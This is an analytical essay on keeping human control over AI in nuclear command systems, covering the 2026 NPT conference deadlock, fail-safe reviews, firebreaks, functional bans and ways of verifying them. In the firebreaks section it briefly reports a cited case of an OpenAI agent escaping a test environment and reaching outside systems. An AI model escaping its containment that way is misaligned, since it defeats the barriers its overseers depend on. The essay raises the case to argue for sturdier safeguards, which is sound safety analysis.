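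The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. Early drafts described Iran's failures to cooperate with inspectors and noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on its facilities. Each side objected to the part about itself. Viet cut nearly all of this but left a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which was in square brackets in the final draft because it was disputed.

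This compromise removed the criticism of the attacks but kept Iran's name. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused it. The NPT already bars Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, so the sentence added no obligation. Its purpose was to single out Iran, in a document that no longer singled out North Korea or mentioned the Zaporizhzhia plant. Viet had dropped both passages in the last round, apparently because Russia opposed them.

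On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put the text forward for a decision. He told reporters that "no one blocked consensus", because he had seen that none existed, and said he wanted to stay neutral. If he had asked the parties to adopt the draft, some delegation would have had to object openly and take the blame. The American representative complained that the parties had not even reached the stage of deciding on the draft, and blamed Iran.

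The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia rejected the idea and China called it a "selective approach" to a package, so those paragraphs were not adopted either.

Viet described the Iran paragraph as "a very important reason" for the failure but also mentioned difficulties in other sections, so a deal between the United States and Iran might not have produced agreement among all the parties. But AI was not among the remaining obstacles. The United States said it had been ready to join a consensus on Rev. 4, and Russia, whose objection to the AI passage Viet had already met, called the text a serious compromise. If the parties had settled the dispute over Iran and adopted the draft, the consensus document would not have mentioned human control.

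### Did all the nuclear-armed states want it gone?

Sethi and Samudra conclude from the deletion that "the nuclear-armed states" refused even soft wording and intend to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. But they name only Russia as objecting, and Rauf writes that Russia alone opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts.

The inference fails for four of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan took no part in the drafting. The claim can only be about the five nuclear-weapon states other than Russia, namely China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

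The consensus rule makes it hard to tell why other governments stayed silent. Any one party can block the entire document, so a conference president has good reason to cut a sentence that draws a firm objection, and no vote records where the other parties stood. Once Russia had objected, other governments that disliked the passage had no need to speak, and some that liked it may have stayed silent to focus on issues they cared about more.

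Much of the bargaining also took place in private. Some parties asked for the plenary to be closed on Tuesday 19 May, and observers had to leave. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) therefore covers the discussion of the draft only as far as paragraph 14. In the zero draft, the disarmament passages were in paragraphs numbered in the fifties. If Rev. 2 kept roughly that order, delegates discussed human control after observers had left. Rauf's statement that Russia was alone refers to earlier drafts, and another state may have joined it in those last days.

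Other evidence supports the view that the five acted together, but it does not show that they coordinated on the sentence about human control. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the text, despite their quarrels with each other. In the Association's press release, Kimball accuses them of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against non-nuclear-weapon states. The commitments that he and Flatoff describe were meant to reduce the number of nuclear weapons and their role, and a sentence on human control would have done neither.

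Several other deletions went against the wishes of at least one of the five. Viet removed the call for a successor to New START. Elbahtimy says this eased a dispute with Washington, but Russia and China both wanted the two largest nuclear powers to negotiate. Viet also removed the language on no-first-use, which China had asked for in its speech on 1 May.

The public record suggests that France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not oppose the substance of the AI language. On 1 May they promised human control in more detail than the draft ever contained, and the draft's phrase "at all times" matches Britain's own pledge. They may have objected to turning a national promise into a collective demand, as they had when they voted against Mexico's resolution. But that resolution asked them to publish policies and would have brought the subject back every year, and the NPT draft did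 neither. No published account describes any of the three as opposing or defending the sentence.

China's position is the least certain. It had promised human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons in its 2024 joint statement with the United States, then abstained on Mexico's resolution. On 18 May, while the plenary was still open, its delegate suggested that all sides make deletions from Rev. 2 and focus on points of agreement, but he did not mention AI. The wording about "no one-size-fits-all" measures in Rev. 3 is close to what China had said about transparency on 1 May, which suggests that China influenced the paragraph on risk reduction. It does not show that China asked Viet to remove the language on human control.

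Another weakness of the bargaining-chip theory is that three of the five governments had publicly offered their concessions, without conditions, three weeks before the passage disappeared. A government that wants to trade a concession later does not usually give it up first. The theory fits Russia somewhat better, because Russia prefers to discuss AI in NC3 among nuclear-armed states as part of wider talks on strategic stability, but even for Russia it is a guess about motive.

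The treatment of the nuclear test ban suggests that the AI passage might have been saved. The United States wanted to weaken or remove the paragraphs supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the vast majority of states resisted, and the final draft still called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty. The language survived because the United States did not refuse to accept the document over it. Nobody has reported a similar effort to keep the language on human control. Its supporters may have tried behind closed doors and failed to persuade Russia, or they may have decided to fight for the test ban and the unequivocal undertaking first. The three Western nuclear powers were in the best position to challenge Russia's claim that the words were unnecessary, because they had just made the same promise.

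## What could both groups agree to, and how could it be checked?

The most promising proposals are ones governments can carry out alone or in pairs, such as internal safety reviews and better crisis communication links. They do not require a nuclear-armed state to open its command system to foreigners, or a disarmament-oriented state to endorse deterrence. Stronger proposals would restrict AI in NC3 directly, but nuclear-armed states resist them, and other governments would struggle to verify compliance.

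### Joint statements and published doctrines

The least demanding proposal is for the five nuclear-weapon states to declare jointly that humans will control nuclear decisions, which each has already said in some form on its own. SIPRI finds that they treat such control as an implicit norm but have never affirmed it in a joint high-level declaration. The most likely wording is the narrow one that China accepted in Lima, which would change nothing in practice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because no leader would have handed the decision to AI anyway.

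A joint statement would still commit Russia to wording that other governments could hold it to, a commitment it has so far avoided. But the precedent is discouraging. In January 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its leaders began to hint at nuclear use.

In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah urged Britain, which then chaired the regular talks among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, to seek a working group on AI rather than only a statement. Technologists would join the delegations, and the group would set minimum standards for human control. However, the five decide by consensus, and Shah reports that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted any additional risk-reduction measures, although both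 had recently been willing to discuss specific tools.

Published doctrines on AI and nuclear weapons would go further, because each government would have to describe its own practice. Most of the General Assembly asked for them in the 2025 resolution, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, also favours them. China is the most likely to object, since it opposes uniform transparency. But a government can publish some information that is of little help to an attacker, as India did in 2003 when it described the structure of its nuclear command, including a political council that alone can authorise nuclear use and an executive council that advises it.

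A doctrine on AI could be just as general and still useful. It could list the tasks a government will never give to software, name the officer who must sign a warning assessment, and specify whether the leader hears that officer's judgment before seeing the software's estimate.

### What would "human control" have to include?

Diplomats have discussed human control of autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. According to SIPRI, negotiators were still working on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in 2025. But their talks have produced a list of what an operator needs. In a 2024 UN report, the list included enough information about the system and the situation, and the ability to limit the system's tasks, change its mission and switch it off.

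The last item, the ability to switch a system off, does not transfer well to NC3. Switching off a drone usually ends the danger, but a leader who loses a warning system in a crisis has less information. Officers in a warning centre would benefit more from being able to see the sensor data without the software's interpretation.

Nikita Gryazin proposes a minimum standard for nuclear decisions in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The standard is workable because officials could test each requirement in an exercise. For example, the first requirement would not be met if a president saw a 95% chance of attack without knowing that software had calculated it.

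Agreement might be easier if governments discussed one function at a time instead of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. SIPRI recommends that they do this separately from the talks on autonomous weapons, perhaps beginning with a UN study that collects states' views. The five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, with China leading the work. A similar glossary for this debate would not bind any state, but it would weaken Russia's argument that the terms are too vague to discuss.

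### Fail-safe reviews

A system fails safe if a breakdown leaves it harmless. The US Air Force used the term "fail-safe" in 1958 for bombers that would take off on warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order. In a fail-safe review, experts look for ways an accident, an intruder or a false warning could lead to nuclear use.

Only the United States is known to have conducted comprehensive reviews of this kind (Berghofer, 2025, *Guarding the unthinkable*). An independent commission conducted the first from 1990 to 1992, and the Navy later added coded locks to its submarine-launched missiles, apparently as a result. Congress ordered the second in its defence act for 2022. The Biden administration finished it shortly before leaving office, and by October 2025 the Trump administration had not publicly commented on it.

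The reviewers had access to secret material but did not work in the nuclear enterprise, so they had some independence and nothing had to be shown to another country. Gryazin wants governments to repeat such reviews as they introduce AI, testing whether someone could corrupt its data or outputs and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* cites American government auditors who found "mission critical cyber vulnerabilities" in nearly all the weapons systems then under development.

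These reviews have support on both sides of the disarmament dispute. The Stockholm Initiative recommended them in 2025. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a network of former officials and experts, asked the five to jointly endorse fail-safe measures at the 2026 Review Conference. In its appeal, published by the European Leadership Network as *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026), the group stressed that a government can strengthen its safeguards without negotiation, a treaty or verification. That makes reviews easy to accept, but it also means that other states learn very little unless the government publishes something.

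France already publishes some information about its nuclear safeguards. Its defence code describes separate chains of responsibility for securing nuclear weapons and for carrying out orders, and officials report to parliament on the arrangements. However, French officials regard the system as specific to France and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe", which is also hard to translate into Chinese or Russian. Britain discloses less. Berghofer proposes that both countries describe their safeguards in papers for NPT meetings, which would reveal no more than France has already made public.

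### Limits by function

Under a limit by function, governments would allow AI in some parts of NC3 and bar it from others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues for using AI in planning and predictive maintenance while keeping human judgment in critical decisions. But "planning" can mean scheduling repairs or choosing which cities and silos to strike.

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association (2026) proposes that no government use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to pick new ones during a nuclear conflict. He would still allow algorithms in early warning. The table compares his approach with a stricter limit that also covers attack assessment.

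| Function | Kimball's proposals | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Allowed | Allowed |
| Early warning and attack assessment | Allowed, if physically disconnected from launch authority | Barred |
| Choosing nuclear targets | Barred | Barred |
| Deciding to launch | Barred | Barred |

The argument for the more permissive rule is that AI could help with early warning, the task that has gone wrong most often. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* points out that processing satellite and radar data faster might give leaders more time. The argument for the stricter rule is that a leader who believes a false warning may launch even if no machine is involved in the launch itself.

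Current American practice may make the stricter rule hard for the United States to accept. In March 2026 Admiral Correll told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and that they help to interpret vast streams of data. He did not say which data. If any of it contributes to attack assessment, the rule would require the United States to remove working software. Governments accept that far less readily than a promise not to install it.

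Every version has borderline cases. A maintenance program that marks a radar as faulty may take it out of service just before an attack. A language model that summarises intelligence for a different office may influence how officers read a missile warning. A rule would have to cover how a program's output is used, as well as where the program runs.

### Firebreaks

Firebreaks are technical barriers that stop an error from causing automatic escalation. Under Kimball's proposal, command systems would block any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. The simplest firebreak is a physical one, in which software that assesses warnings runs on computers with no link to those that format and send launch orders. Its results would appear on a screen, and an officer would have to enter any instruction by hand. This would prevent a faulty or hacked program from sending an order, although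 the program could still mislead people.

Gryazin supports layered firebreaks and cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. The case shows that a developer's assurances about a model's behavior cannot replace barriers that work when those assurances prove wrong, though Gryazin accepts that it does not show that a language model could break into NC3.

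Each new barrier helps prevent unauthorised launches but may make it harder for an authorised order to get through quickly, which matters to nuclear planners. The first American fail-safe commission had to consider both problems together. An emergency off switch, which SIPRI discusses as a possible safeguard, would also give an enemy something to attack.

Firebreaks also don't stop bad advice. In the test case from the section on promises, the president approves a strike that software ranked first, and people handle every order after that, so no firebreak would interrupt it. Kimball's separate ban on AI in target selection would address the ranking, but not the estimate that an attack was 95% likely.

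Engineers and officials still have to work out most of the details. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to develop a menu of specific measures. Its organisers plan to test the measures in tabletop exercises based on the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The second stage matters because a measure designed for a country with submarines and hundreds of silos may not suit Pakistan.

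### A binding agreement, or no AI at all

More than 200 people met near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, which calls for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels, stronger crisis communications and the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time frame.

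The word "reckless" would be difficult to use in a treaty because no government will describe its own integration of AI that way, and the word implies that some other kind of integration is acceptable. The participants did make one clear demand, that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. A treaty limited to that demand would be fairly easy to draft, but it would only make legally binding what most nuclear-armed states have promised.

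A treaty obligation could still matter because it would remain even if a state's own reasons for restraint no longer applied. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully understood. That reason could disappear as the technology improves.

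SIPRI suggests a different ban, on autonomous systems that carry nuclear weapons, as an achievable first step. No state is thought to operate one yet, so most governments would give up nothing. Russia's planned Poseidon drone is the obvious obstacle. The ban would also have to cover conventional drones able to carry nuclear warheads, or states could relabel their nuclear systems as conventional. Even then, it would not cover warning software.

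Both groups could also agree on rules of behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. The two countries reached that agreement during the Cold War and without reducing their fleets. Compliance would be harder to check for AI, however, because states cannot observe each other's classifiers the way each navy could see whether the other kept its distance.

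The United States rejects UN control over AI, and Russia thinks any commitment would be premature, so a global treaty is unlikely soon. Gryazin proposes starting with voluntary steps modelled on the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce large exercises. Governments could describe their principles for human control, give notice of exercises that use autonomous systems and agree on whom to call after an AI-related incident.

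Excluding AI from NC3 entirely would be the strongest measure, but it has the least support. No government unambiguously demanded it in the UN or NPT debates described above. Military commands would have to remove tools they already use, including some that only sort data or predict repair needs. Full exclusion would also be harder to verify than a narrower ban, because inspectors would need to search an entire command system for any trained model.

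### Measures that need not mention AI

Crisis links are the least controversial of these measures. Russia and the United States run centres that exchange notifications around the clock, and Shah reports that the centres have never lost contact. Other pairs of states have weaker arrangements or none. The five nuclear-weapon states form 10 pairs and all nine nuclear-armed states form 36, so a separate hotline for each pair would become unwieldy.

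CATALINK is a plan for a single channel that the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could use. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American organization developing it, describes the plan in *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026). The design relies on open-source technology so every government can inspect what it is using. That is a sensible answer to mutual suspicion, and it matters more now that AI can imitate a leader's voice.

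The institute has an interest in reporting demand for such a link, but states have also expressed support themselves. At the 2026 conference, 50 countries backed a Swiss-led statement on risk reduction that included crisis communication channels. Mexico named such channels among its four main priorities. A separate group including the United States, Britain, Japan and Brazil called for "crisis-proof communication lines".

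A hotline helps only if someone answers and there is time to talk. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A telephone call could not have settled the question in that time, but an earlier agreement not to fire such missiles near command centres might have.

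Lower alert levels would do more to prevent an accidental launch. If missiles need a day of preparation before launch, an error that lasts minutes, like the one in 1979, cannot cause a launch, whatever software produced it.

Nuclear-armed states object that missiles in silos could be destroyed before they were ready, and that a race to restore readiness in a crisis would look threatening. Both objections have force, but they are weaker for a state whose submarines can survive a first strike, because it can retaliate later. A president could also keep the missiles ready but abandon plans to fire them on warning, which would avoid the race. However, SIPRI finds that states which rely on launch on warning seem to be holding to it more firmly, and that China and perhaps India may be moving towards it.

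Some ways of lowering nuclear alert levels are easy to check, such as taking warheads off missiles, because inspectors can see whether a warhead is there. Others are impossible to check. In 1994 the United States and Russia promised to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but neither could confirm that the other had done so, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. A promise about software would also be mostly impossible to check.

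### What could an outsider observe?

Arms inspectors usually measure physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Any trained inspector could repeat the measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. Missile launchers are even easier to check, since satellites can count many of them.

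Software in a secret system is hard to inspect this way. A government can show inspectors one program and run another, or change the program after they leave. Even access to the real program might not settle the question because, as Fujimoto and Benz note, researchers cannot yet explain a neural network's inner workings in a way all experts accept. Access would also show a potential enemy how to deceive the system.

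Inspectors could use cryptography to check that a government's warning software had not changed, without seeing the code. The government would give them a hash of the software, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Altering the file changes the hash, so inspectors could later confirm that the two still matched. But a match would prove only that one file was unchanged, not what the program does or whether another program sends it data. Inspectors would also have to trust the machine that calculated the hash.

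Governments would therefore have to rely mainly on evidence about people and procedures.

| Source of evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| National reports | Which tasks AI performs and who is responsible | Anything a government leaves out |
| Budgets and contracts | Purchases of training data or AI services | Secret spending |
| Briefings for other governments | Whether officials can explain their own procedures | What officers do in practice |
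| Observed exercises | Whether people check the software, and how long it takes | Behaviour when no one is watching |
| Procedural audits | How often officers overrule the software | Systems hidden from the auditors |

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts, and the Arms Control Association has also called for independent audits. Reports would be weak evidence at first, but a government that described its warning procedure every year would have to keep its account consistent or explain why it had changed.

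Briefings are more useful when officials have to apply their rules to a case. Shah suggests that each of the five states describe how its doctrine would work at successive stages of an invented crisis, and explain how it interprets the others' doctrines. The crisis could include a stage at which software reports an attack but the radars detect nothing. If officials had never decided whose judgment would prevail, they would find that hard to hide.

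During exercises, auditors could plant errors in the software's output and count how many the officers catch. If officers caught all 30 planted errors, the auditors could be 95% confident that the officers' miss rate was below about 10%, since officers who missed 10% of errors would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The auditors would need about 300 planted errors, all caught, to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%. Few commands would run that many trials, and officers who expect a test may be more alert than usual.

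Logs from daily work avoid that problem. An auditor could use them to check how long officers spent on each assessment and how often they changed it. If officers approved every output within two seconds, they were probably not exercising control. If they never overruled the software in a year, the software may have been very accurate or they may have stopped checking, and the planted errors would help to tell which.

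### A worked example: no AI in attack assessment

To keep AI out of attack assessment, the five nuclear-weapon states would first need a definition of AI that covers the machine-learning systems they worry about but excludes the rule-based programs they already use. They might agree that no program whose behaviour was learned from data may identify a missile launch, estimate the chance of an attack or change the confidence level a warning centre reports.

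Each of the five governments would declare where assessment begins and ends, which programs it uses and which officer is responsible. It would keep the detailed descriptions at home and give the hashes of the approved software to its own cleared auditors. The auditors would publish a short statement each year, and officials would brief the other four governments. Once a year, the five would watch each other's officers handle a fictional warning on an unclassified simulator.

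Some years later, one government installs a neural network to filter out false infrared alarms. Officials call it a signal-processing upgrade. The filter never issues an attack warning, but it determines which signals the officers see, so it breaks the rule, even though the officials may sincerely believe it doesn't.

If a state adds an AI filter to its warning software, auditors have the best chance of noticing, because the software's hash no longer matches the one on record. If the filter runs on a separate computer at a satellite ground station, however, the hash may still match. Foreign governments have only indirect clues, each of which also has an innocent explanation. They might learn of a contract for labelled infrared images, notice that assessments in the annual exercise have become faster, or hear from an informant.

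Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign government initially sees a 10% chance of a breach, and that such a clue appears in 60% of cases where a state is cheating and 20% of cases where it is not. If the clues are independent, one raises the estimated chance to 25%, a second to 50% and a third to 75%. That is enough to justify awkward questions, but few governments would denounce an agreement on such evidence.

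The next step would be private consultation, as in the commission where American and Russian officials discussed complaints under New START. The accused government could admit the filter and remove it, argue that it falls outside the definition, or let another state's experts question its auditors. It could also refuse to answer on grounds of secrecy, and the other states would then be unable to prove their suspicion.

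Budgets, congressional hearings and journalists would also probably expose a breach in the United States sooner than similar sources would in China or Russia, so American negotiators would have reason to complain that the agreement constrained their country most.

Yet checking this ban might require less certainty than checking a limit on warheads. A hundred hidden warheads could give a state a military advantage, while a hidden classifier in its warning system would only let it assess warnings somewhat faster and would introduce new errors that endanger its own population. States would therefore be less tempted to cheat, and the risk of embarrassment might deter them even if the checks were imperfect. This argument does not apply to AI that finds an opponent's submarines, because that could give a state a large advantage.

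### Do safeguards make nuclear weapons look acceptable?

In 2023 the United States asked other governments to endorse a political declaration on military AI. An early draft included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, officials from non-nuclear-armed states objected in private that the sentence might legitimise human decisions to use those weapons, and the United States dropped it when seeking wider support. The objection thus removed a small commitment on AI from the declaration without reducing the number of warheads.

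The fear that risk reduction will replace disarmament has some basis, as Berghofer acknowledges. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, but in the same article it says risk reduction is gaining ground as "a viable alternative" while the NPT bargain is stalled. A government that wants to delay disarmament could easily use such language.

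Berghofer replies that nuclear-armed states owe everyone an account of how they prevent accidents, whatever one thinks of their arsenals. A country can ask for that account without approving of the arsenals, just as it can demand safety inspections at a neighbour's reactor while campaigning to close it. Careful wording also helps. The 2024 REAIM blueprint restored nearly the same sentence with its caveat about disarmament, and this time 61 states supported the text.

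Wording cannot prevent a government from using safeguards as an excuse, so disarmament-oriented states might also ask for a scheduled review of progress on Article VI. They could accept reports on AI in NC3 on condition that this review takes place at the same meetings. The nuclear-armed states would dislike this condition, but they could not easily argue that it endangered their security.

### Does transparency help an enemy?

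Nuclear-armed states, by contrast, worry that an enemy could exploit what they disclose. An enemy who knows that a warning centre uses a classifier may try to corrupt its training data. One who knows that officers need four minutes to check a result could plan an attack that leaves them only three.

Most of the useful information concerns who is responsible for what, rather than how well systems perform. Other governments can learn that a named officer must examine the sensor data without learning how sensitive the sensors are. France's published safeguards show that this is possible, and Gryazin's proposals for European exchanges explicitly exclude disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems.

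Some facts would be both useful and dangerous to reveal, including how much time officers need and which errors they missed in exercises. Domestic auditors could see these facts and publish only whether the system met a standard set in advance. This is a weak form of verification, because foreign governments would have to trust the auditors. But secrecy also carries risks for the state that insists on it, because a rival that knows nothing about its safeguards may assume the worst during a crisis.
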